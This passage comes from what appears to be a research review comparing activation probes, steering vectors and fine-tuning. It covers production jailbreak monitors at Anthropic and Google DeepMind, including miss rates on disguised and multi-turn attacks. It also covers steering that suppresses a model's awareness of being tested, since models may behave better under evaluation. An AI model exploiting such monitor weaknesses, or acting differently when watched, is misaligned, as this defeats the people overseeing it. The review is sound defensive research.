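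A rough calculation puts the crossover in about the same place. Suppose the probe labels each pair correctly with probability p and makes its mistakes at random. Wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, which shrinks the average signal per pair by a factor of 2p − 1 while the noise stays about the same. N probe labels are then worth about

N(2p − 1)²

original labels. The probes were 57 to 62 percent accurate on HH-RLHF, so 50,000 of their labels would be worth between about 1,000 and 2,900 original ones. The match may be partly luck, because a probe's mistakes aren't random. If it consistently prefers longer responses, for example, fine-tuning will learn that preference too, and more unlabeled data won't correct it.

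Galatolo and Beloucif found that direct preference optimization was the most sensitive to wrong labels of the four training methods they tried. With a variant called IPO, Qwen 3 14B trained on probe labels won 85 percent of comparisons against a model trained on all 50,000 original labels. A model trained on labels that are wrong about 40 percent of the time shouldn't win by that much, so training on the original labels probably went badly in that run.

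Whether a probe or fine-tuned classifier is worth training depends on how well a model can label the data from a prompt alone. When prompted to choose the better response, Qwen 3 14B matched 90 percent of Nectar's labels, well above the 75 percent for the probe on the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. On HH-RLHF, the same 14B model matched only 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while a probe trained on 500 labels gave a usable signal.

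## Reports from production models

Companies that monitor models in use can save computation with probes, an advantage that laboratory comparisons tend to leave out. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, while a separate fine-tuned classifier has to process every conversation again. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both put probes on live models, and both found that a probe works best when a language model checks the doubtful cases. Reports of steering live models are rarer and less encouraging.

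### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic blocks jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe that detects harm has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

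The researchers solved this by changing the loss. At each token t, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes a score from it, as any linear probe does. Training averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal. Each averaged score z̄ₜ then determines how much its position counts in the loss:

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

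where the sum covers all positions s in the exchange. If the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −3 and 3, the third point gets 99.7 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily. This suits the way Anthropic uses the probe, since a single flag can stop the rest of a reply.

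The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. The model in the paper's example has 46 layers and activations 4,096 numbers wide, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The researchers compared a probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third of that size. They adjusted each detector to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use, and ran all three on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the successful attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and nearly as few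 as the Haiku one. Although all three detectors refused ordinary conversations at the same rate, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the training exchanges, which fits the idea that probes need less data. But the paper gives neither the number of exchanges nor the fine-tuned classifiers' results on smaller samples, so outsiders can't work out where a crossover would fall. The comparison also leaves out the strongest fine-tuned detector, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Sonnet 4 itself. Anthropic used that detector's outputs as the probe's training labels, although labels from the original data worked about as well.

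#### Why the probe comes first

A detector that only escalates exchanges to a second classifier can have a much higher false-alarm rate than one that refuses requests directly. For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran its full system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without enforcing the decisions. The probe sent 5.5 percent of the traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system marked 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges. At that threshold, the probe would have been a poor basis for refusals on its own.

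An earlier system screened all traffic with a small language model, which accounted for about 77 percent of the compute, and passed about 10 percent of traffic to the Haiku classifier. Replacing the small model with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves the other 23 percent. Escalating 5.5 percent of traffic instead of 10 reduces that to about 13 percent, or an eighth of the original compute, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

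Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone. Their errors were less similar than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers. The final system weights the probe's score at 55 percent and the Haiku classifier's at 45 percent.

There is only weak evidence that the system is also harder to defeat than its predecessor. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference.

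### Long inputs to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Some test prompts contained a harmful request next to or within several whole codebases, and these prompts could approach a million tokens.

The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request in a long prompt barely changes the result. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 for a prompt with only harmless tokens. The table shows how this probe and several alternatives performed, in percent. The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than missed attacks.

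| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
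| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens prevents this but can cause false positives, because among a million harmless tokens a few will probably score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

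More short examples probably wouldn't have solved this, because the ordinary attention probe already performed well on short attacks. It also matched the more elaborate designs on standard datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source. As in the controlled label sweeps, the kind of example mattered more than the number.

The probes had similar overall error to the large prompted models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. According to the paper's text, one probe outperformed all the language models, but the paper's table lists an error of 2.5 percent for that probe and 2.0 percent for Flash. The error bars are too wide to establish either ranking.

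The overall figures do not show the window probe's weakness on unfamiliar attacks. The probe missed 42 percent of the requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, while prompted Flash missed 21 percent. On multi-turn attacks, the probe missed 26 percent and Flash missed 14 percent. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more of them might have helped. Kramár and colleagues reduced the overall error below that of Flash alone by sending the most uncertain 8 percent of cases to Flash. They did not test a fine-tuned detector, so their results do not show whether one trained on the same 3,175 labels would have done better.

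### A few examples from deployment

A company preparing a monitor often has plenty of machine-written training data and very few real examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested that situation using open models and public datasets, not a production system. The researchers trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the tests used other sources, including medical records and conversations with chatbots.

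The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, better than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and somewhat worse than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless conversations, it caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55 percent. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, such a probe would flag 43 real cases and 999 false ones in every 100,000 conversations. That many false positives may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to check again, but not for refusing requests.

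Adding just 32 labeled examples from the deployment data clearly improved the probe. With more, it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest prompted detector. Combining real and machine-written examples worked better than using real ones alone, even with 256 real examples, though the advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew.

The 32 examples may be hard to collect because half of them were high-stakes. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, finding 16 would take labeling about 16,000 random conversations. The researchers acknowledge that they never gave these examples to the fine-tuned detectors, which might have improved just as much from them.

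Both kinds of detector were trained on varying amounts of machine-written data. The probes needed about as little data as a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, and less than Llama 3.1 8B. Since the 8B model scored higher in the main comparison, this looks like the crossover that the rule of thumb predicts, although the probes had the advantage of reading a 70B model's activations.

### Steering Gemini

A Google DeepMind team tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful by steering, and described the attempt in 2025 on turntrout, a team member's website. The difference in means had worked on Gemini 1.0 but apparently not on 1.5, so the team used a method from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). The method trains a vector by gradient descent so that adding it makes the correct answer to a question more likely and the incorrect one less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. In the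 team's tests, ordinary direct preference optimization produced equally good vectors.

The team used 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the steering vector raised accuracy by 16 points, while putting the same 256 questions in the prompt raised it by only 4. Rank-1 LoRA raised it by 17.8 points, so fine-tuning was already slightly ahead of steering. Combining LoRA with the vector raised accuracy by 19 points, but the difference from LoRA alone was smaller than its standard error.

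An updated version of Gemini 1.5 changed the ranking. The vector still raised accuracy, from 75 to 92.6 percent, but 256 examples in the prompt now raised it to 95 percent, and LoRA did at least as well. Adding the vector to LoRA no longer helped. The team concluded that the first version had been unusually bad at learning from examples in its prompt, which had made steering look better than it was. Prompting beat steering here, as it does on benchmarks such as *AXBENCH*, but only after the model improved.

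The results with very little data changed too. On the first version, one training step on a single question had raised accuracy by more than 10 points. On the updated version, a single question produced no statistically significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 questions. By the rule of thumb, steering would have been the better choice with that little data.

Other early successes also disappeared. A large apparent gain on HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up answers, came from a labeling error that had reversed the correct answers. An internal client who had strongly preferred steered responses now strongly preferred prompted ones. The team also came to distrust the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because a vector could raise the score by exploiting patterns in the questions. With only 256 validation questions, they could trust only gains of about 10 points or more.

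The team ended the project because steering no longer beat the standard alternatives. Steering still had one practical advantage over prompting, because a vector adds almost no computation to a request, whereas 256 examples in a prompt make every request take longer to process. LoRA has the same advantage once it is merged into the weights.

The Alignment Forum copy, which credits Mark Kurzeja as a coauthor, describes the result as "largely negative". Companies publish few such accounts. If the team had published before the update, it would have reported a success at 256 examples and an even more striking one at a single example, with the HaluEval error uncorrected.

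### System cards

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a cybersecurity safeguard much like the one for weapons. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a fine-tuned classifier, which decides together with the probe whether to block them. Anthropic started from a set of harmful exchanges, varied them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and kept adding attacks that automated testers found. Because the training data keep changing in response to the detectors, it may not be possible to compare two methods at a fixed number of labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the model's cyber safeguards match Fable 5's, except that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code.

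The original Fable 5 card named steering as a possible safeguard against the use of Claude to develop competing frontier models. In the passage, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at this work without telling the user, and listed prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic abandoned the hidden safeguard within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and flagged requests now go visibly to an older model. The reversal provides little evidence of how well steering worked, and the passage doesn't establish which of the three methods Anthropic had used.

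Steering has a more established use in testing models before release. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and measure how its behavior changes. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used steering and fine-tuning to make tests seem more realistic to the model, and separately steered against its awareness of being graded. Side effects that would be unacceptable in a product can be acceptable in testing, because researchers can remove the vector afterward and customers never receive the steered responses.

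Google DeepMind's interpretability team recently changed Gemini 3 Flash's weights to make a lasting change in its behavior. According to an informal update on LessWrong, the team gave the model chosen traits by training it on documents that describe Gemini as having them. Few reports describe steering in products. Companies may have tried it and found prompting or training better, as the Gemini 1.5 team did. They may equally be using it and have no reason to say so, especially for safeguards that work better when attackers don't know about them.

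## Repeated training: how stable each method is

The Gemini team's steering result changed when Google updated the model. Results can also change when a team repeats the work on the same model. A different sample of examples or a different random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples, can produce a different steering vector or fine-tuned model. A method that works on average may still fail on particular inputs, and a poor choice of steering coefficient or learning rate can make a good method perform poorly. More data helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

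### Different examples

Yang and colleagues used five random sets of 24 responses and kept the starting values and steering coefficient the same, so their results also show how much the sample matters. For each concept, they took the standard deviation of the gain across the sets, then averaged over concepts. The table gives this average, called the spread, for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Mean gain | Spread | Spread divided by gain |
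|---|---|---|---|
| All-layer vectors that imitate prompting | 0.628 | 0.119 | 0.19 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.124 | 0.23 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| RePS | 0.202 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.375 | 0.161 | 0.43 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.039 | 1.47 |
| Random split (control) | −0.017 | 0.034 | – |

The difference in means has the smallest spread of the real methods in the table, but its average gain is smaller than that spread. If the gains followed a bell curve with this mean and spread, the method would lower the score in about one of every four sets of 24 responses. With LoRA's mean and spread, this would almost never happen. Concepts differ, so this is only a rough guide, but the difference in means is the least reliable method relative to its gain.

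The spread is small because a method that rarely gets the concept into an answer scores zero on most prompts, whichever examples it uses. The control supports this explanation, since its vector is unrelated to the concept and its spread is only slightly smaller.

Full fine-tuning has the largest spread, as expected of the most flexible method, but its figures come from only 20 concepts. The ratio for the difference in means may be much better on larger models, since its gain from 24 responses was about eight times as large on Gemma 2 9B.

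Steering vectors seem to depend much less on the sample when they are built from more examples. *Genesis Steering* (2026) built vectors from ten random subsets, each with 128 positive and 128 negative examples. It measured steering success across jailbreaks, wrongly refused requests and ordinary instructions, and the ten vectors scored 0.949 to 0.981 on one model and 0.929 to 0.965 on another. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds vectors from sparse autoencoder features, drew its examples twice for Gemma 2 2B. The two resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, and their effects on behavior were also similar.

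Two teams would probably collect their examples differently, so random subsets of one collection show only part of the instability. *Genesis Steering* also selected examples by estimating how likely they were to have appeared in a model's training data. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, vectors from these subsets scored 0.06 to 0.45 lower than vectors from random subsets of the same size.

### How many pairs a steering vector needs

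In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly the difference in means stabilizes as contrastive pairs are added, for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behavior, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then computed new vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most behaviors, the average cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

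These figures are somewhat too high because the smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so they share some of its noise. Let q be the total variance of the individual pair differences divided by the squared length of their true average. The expected cosine between a vector from m of the pairs and the reference is then about

√((1 + q/500) / (1 + q/m))

If the pairs had no common direction, q would be infinite and the formula would reduce to √(m/500), so pure noise would give a cosine of 0.45 with 100 pairs. The correction is much smaller for a real behavior. A cosine of 0.90 with 100 pairs implies a q of about 31, and the vector's cosine with the true direction is then about 0.87. But two teams that each collected their own 100 pairs would get vectors about 40 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.76.

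More pairs bring the vector closer to a fixed direction, but that direction depends on the format of the prompts. Braun tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five sample answers or the final answer letter. Vectors for the same behavior in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. When the prompts included an instruction and left out the final answer letter, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviors. Every positive prompt contained the same kind of instruction, which probably made the difference between positive and negative prompts more consistent across pairs.

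These fast-settling vectors steered no more reliably than the others. All seven formats moved the model in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. If vectors from repeated samples have a high cosine similarity, a team has enough pairs to estimate its vector, but the vector may still not work.

### Different random seeds

The difference in means has no random starting values, so the same examples always give the same vector. Learned steering and fine-tuning can vary from run to run even on identical data. Hsu and colleagues repeated their 10-demonstration experiment with four random seeds. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks and its standard deviation across seeds.

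| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual steering | 56.5 ± 1.6 | 86.5 ± 0.6 | 82.7 ± 0.7 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| LoRA | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 0.5 | 74.3 ± 0.9 | 71.7 ± 1.3 |
| ReFT | 56.9 ± 1.7 | 70.1 ± 0.4 | 66.0 ± 0.8 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |
| Fixed-coefficient steering | 51.3 ± 0 | 65.1 ± 0 | 73.8 ± 0 | 74.4 ± 0 |

The three trained methods are about equally stable, with an average standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points. Fixed-coefficient steering shows no variation because it has no random step once the data are fixed. New labeled prompts would still change its direction and perhaps its coefficient.

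In the main experiment, contextual steering beat LoRA by 2.1 points on Llama 3.2 1B, but when scores are averaged over four seeds, contextual steering, LoRA and ReFT are effectively tied on that model. On the other three models, contextual steering leads LoRA by 8 to 17 points, a gap far too large to be due to the choice of seed.

Averaging over 11 tasks also hides much of the variation on each one. If the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation for a typical task would be about 3.3 (√11) times that of the average. That would be between 2 and 3 points, enough to change the ranking in a close comparison on a single behavior.

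Fine-tuning results on standard classification tasks vary by a similar amount, and sometimes more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds for each task. The standard deviation in accuracy was 4.3 points (variance 18.2) on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.6 points (variance 12.8) on COPA, which asks about causes and effects. It was under 0.3 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper suggests that the steadier tasks have larger datasets or simpler distinctions to learn. This supports the idea that more data reduces seed variance, but doesn't separate the effect of dataset size from that of task difficulty.

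A large dataset doesn't always remove the problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train models to reason in Greek. They repeated one run on 59,107 examples with three seeds and changed nothing else.

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Missing final answer line | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
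| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The last column gives the share of letters in a typical reasoning text that were Greek. Training had about 1,850 updates, so an extremely short run can't explain the variation. The low score seems to be an occasional failure rather than steady noise, though three runs are too few to show how often it happens. Part of the drop reflects a change in how the model answers more than a loss of ability. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

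Every training example demonstrated reasoning in Greek, and this behavior was the same with all three seeds. Accuracy varied widely, but training hadn't improved it. The untrained model scored 77.2, slightly above all three runs. Similarly, a team that fine-tunes a chatbot to flatter users less may find that sycophancy falls by about the same amount in every run while performance on other tasks varies.

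Measuring that variation properly takes many training runs. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Many comparisons in earlier sections use one run per method and depend on gaps of that size.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

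Even a perfectly estimated steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the difference in means on 40 datasets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

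where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They varied the steering coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. A positive slope means that steering works as intended, and a negative slope means that it backfires. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

The average change in m can be positive even when steering makes many answers worse. Suppose a vector raises m by 3 when the wanted answer is "Yes" and lowers it by 1 when the wanted answer is "No". If the two kinds of question are equally common, m rises by 1 on average, even though it falls on half of the questions.

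Differences like this were common in the experiment. Some behaviors were easier to steer when the wanted answer was "Yes", and others when it was option A or option B. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the answers in the training data so that the vector would not simply represent a letter or a word. But balancing can't make the model respond equally to the vector whichever answer is wanted. Correcting for the model's existing preference for one letter doesn't help either, because the differences are in how much steering changes that preference. In many datasets, the answer format left much of the variation between questions unexplained.

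The vectors were also tested under new instructions, such as a system prompt that discourages the behavior and a user message that encourages it. They usually still worked, but less well on average, especially on Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. That is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want steering to produce behavior the model wouldn't otherwise show.

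#### Predicting which behaviors will fail

Braun found the same problem on his 36 datasets. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. He found two warning signs in the activations used to build the vector.

One is how well the pairs agree. For each pair, he took the activation with the wanted answer minus the activation with the other answer, then computed the cosine between this difference and the steering vector. Behaviors with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The other sign is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. After projecting them onto the vector's direction, he calculated

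d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

which is the distance between the two averages in units of their typical standard deviation. A larger d′ also went with more reliable steering.

When the pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel and the steering vector is short. For the most steerable behaviors, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. More data wouldn't help much at these ratios. Even at a ratio of 5, where q is about 24, 100 pairs would give a vector with a cosine of 0.90 with the true average. Yet for the six least steerable behaviors, vectors built from 250 pairs still moved about half of the questions the wrong way. The pairs were enough to find the average direction, but that direction didn't suit every question.

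*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across individual models. The inverse of this ratio determines how many examples it takes to estimate a difference in means, so a behavior that needs many examples is also likely to be hard to steer.

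Part of that correlation may arise because vector length affects both measures. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the change in m per unit of coefficient, so a longer vector has a larger effect at the same coefficient, and it also raises their predictor. The share of questions that move the wrong way depends less on the vector's length, which makes Braun's results on that share more persuasive. Both studies show only correlations on multiple-choice questions, so they can't establish what causes steering to fail.

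More varied or better-labeled examples might still help. Tan and colleagues suggest that some of their datasets may have been too small or too poor in quality. In Braun's study, changing the prompt format changed which questions moved the wrong way, but 29 to 43 percent did in each of the seven formats. He concludes that better training data alone can't solve the problem, and that some behaviors need an edit that depends on the input. Neither study tested LoRA or contextual steering, which can provide such an edit, so it is unclear how many questions would move the wrong way after fine-tuning.

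#### Other languages

Yang and colleagues tested another change of input, from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and included fine-tuning in the test. They define retention as the average gain in the other four languages divided by the gain in English.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| All-layer vectors that imitate prompting | 0.92 | 0.96 |
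| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| RePS | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.88 |

LoRA kept nearly all of its gain on both models, while the difference in means lost more than half of its gain on the smaller one. Steering itself doesn't cause this loss, since the vectors that imitate prompting did as well as LoRA. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA on both models, though its results cover only 13 and 15 concepts.

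On the 2B model, the difference in means added the concept about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but it reduced the quality of the answers more. Steering lowered the fluency rating by 0.26 out of 2 in English and by 0.58 in the other languages, where the drop in relevance was also more than twice as large. Yang and colleagues used one coefficient for all five languages, so a weaker setting might have worked better outside English.

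Retention can make a weak method look worse than it is, because a small loss is a large share of a small gain. On the 9B model, the difference in means and LoRA both lost about 0.04 points outside English, but LoRA's gain in English was twice as large. The experiment didn't vary the amount or language of the training data. A few examples in each target language might help more than many extra English ones, just as variety often mattered more than quantity for detectors.

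### Coefficients and learning rates

The best steering coefficient can change with the number of examples, because noise makes the estimated difference in means longer than the true one. With a noise-to-signal ratio of 25, a vector from 12 examples of each kind is about 1.5 times as long as one from 72 of each. A coefficient chosen with the larger dataset would push activations about 50 percent further with the smaller one, without moving them any further in the right direction. Fixing the vector's length instead shrinks the useful part of the push by about a third with the smaller dataset. More data reduces both problems, because the vector's length and direction both become more stable.

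A team could search for a new coefficient after each new sample, but the search is slow. It took Hsu and colleagues between 35 minutes and three hours per task, depending on the model. Learning the coefficient rule for contextual steering took less than four minutes.

More examples don't help when no single coefficient suits the whole task. Hsu and colleagues asked models to edit a document in two opposite ways and also copy it exactly. They found that many coefficients strong enough to produce a behavior on its own broke the required output format, while a weaker coefficient preserved the format but didn't produce the behavior.

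There is less evidence on learning rates for fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues report that LoRA and ReFT needed a lower rate at ranks 4 and 8 than at rank 1, and Thinking Machines found that short LoRA runs need a higher rate than long ones. A rate chosen for 10 demonstrations may therefore be wrong for 1,000. None of these studies varied the steering coefficient and the learning rate over comparable ranges, so they don't show which is easier to get wrong.

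Steering makes mistakes easier to fix, since a team can change the coefficient without retraining, whereas changing the learning rate requires a new run. LoRA has part of this advantage, because a team can scale the finished correction BA to weaken or strengthen its effect, as Xu and colleagues did when they compared weight updates with steering vectors.

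## Measurements of side effects

Steering or fine-tuning a model to flatter users less might also make it worse at arithmetic, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or less fluent. Stronger interventions usually cause more side effects, so a method can show few of them simply because it changes the model very little. In the broadest test so far, no steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also doing more harm. Neither steering nor fine-tuning always has fewer side effects than the other.

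### Comparing methods at equal effect

Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength only by its effect on the target behavior, which can allow large losses in other abilities. One of their baselines adds a difference in means to the activations at every layer. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's truthfulness score from 46.1 to 76.8, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics, averaged over four target behaviors, fell from 75.2 to 14.0 percent. A smaller coefficient would probably have raised truthfulness less and preserved more of the model's accuracy in mathematics.

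A fair comparison varies the strength of each method, plots harm against effect, and compares the harm where the effects are equal. One can also compare effects at equal harm. Sun and colleagues, who turn steering vectors into weight changes, did this by matching accuracy on unrelated tasks. Their edits then beat the best steering baseline by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening a model's reasoning.

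Fine-tuning is harder to compare because most studies test a fine-tuned model at only one strength, which gives a single point instead of a curve of effect against harm. One result is still clearly better than another if it has a larger effect and does less harm. If the method with the larger effect also does more harm, the choice depends on how much harm a team will accept.

### Eleven side effects in SteerScope

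Yang and colleagues measured eleven side effects in SteerScope, alongside how clearly a model expressed the target concept.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Relevance | whether answers still address the instruction |
| Fluency | whether the text reads naturally |
| MMLU | knowledge of many subjects |
| SuperGLUE | language understanding |
| MATH | the easiest level of a set of mathematics problems |
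| IFEval | obeying instructions that a program can check |
| TruthfulQA | resisting common misconceptions |
| BBQ, ambiguous | social bias when the text leaves the answer open |
| BBQ, disambiguated | social bias when the text settles the answer |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | how often the model answers unsafely |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | how often the model refuses anyway |

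For each measure, they computed

harm = (score before − score after) / range

and reversed the sign where a lower score is better. The range is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. An average harm of 0.10 therefore means that the eleven measures got worse by 10 percent of their ranges on average.

On both Gemma 2 models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a higher average harm. The clearest example is the all-layer vectors that imitate prompting, which beat prompting on the overall score. They raised the concept rating by 1.20 points out of 2 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with an average harm of 0.11 and 0.12. A team that needs the concept to appear more strongly than prompting allows may still accept that harm.

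Counting all eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. With weights drawn uniformly, no other method had both a stronger effect than prompting and less harm in 99.8 percent of draws on the 2B model and 99.9 percent on the 9B model. With nearly equal weights, this was true in every draw. When a few measures carried most of the weight, it was true in 89 percent of draws on the 2B model and 92 percent on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a better chance of finding a method that beats prompting.

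These comparisons included the fine-tuned models, so LoRA and full fine-tuning also almost never beat prompting on both counts. The table gives a more precise comparison, using the English results from the test across languages. It lists the gain in concept rating and the losses in relevance and fluency, all out of 2.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
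|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.207 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| All-layer vectors that imitate prompting | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 |
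| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

On the 2B model, LoRA had smaller side effects than most steering methods. It expressed the concept more strongly than RePS and ReFT-r1 and lost less relevance and fluency than either. On the 9B model, the all-layer vectors had a much larger effect than LoRA, with almost the same losses in relevance and fluency. Prompting was better than LoRA on all three measures on the 9B model.

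Full fine-tuning seems to have larger side effects than LoRA. On the 9B model, it raised concept scores about as much as LoRA did but reduced relevance nearly three times as much. The size of this gap is uncertain because full fine-tuning was tested on so few concepts.

Harm alone is a misleading measure. On the 2B model, the difference in means lost slightly less relevance than LoRA, but it achieved less than a third of LoRA's concept gain and lost nine times as much fluency.

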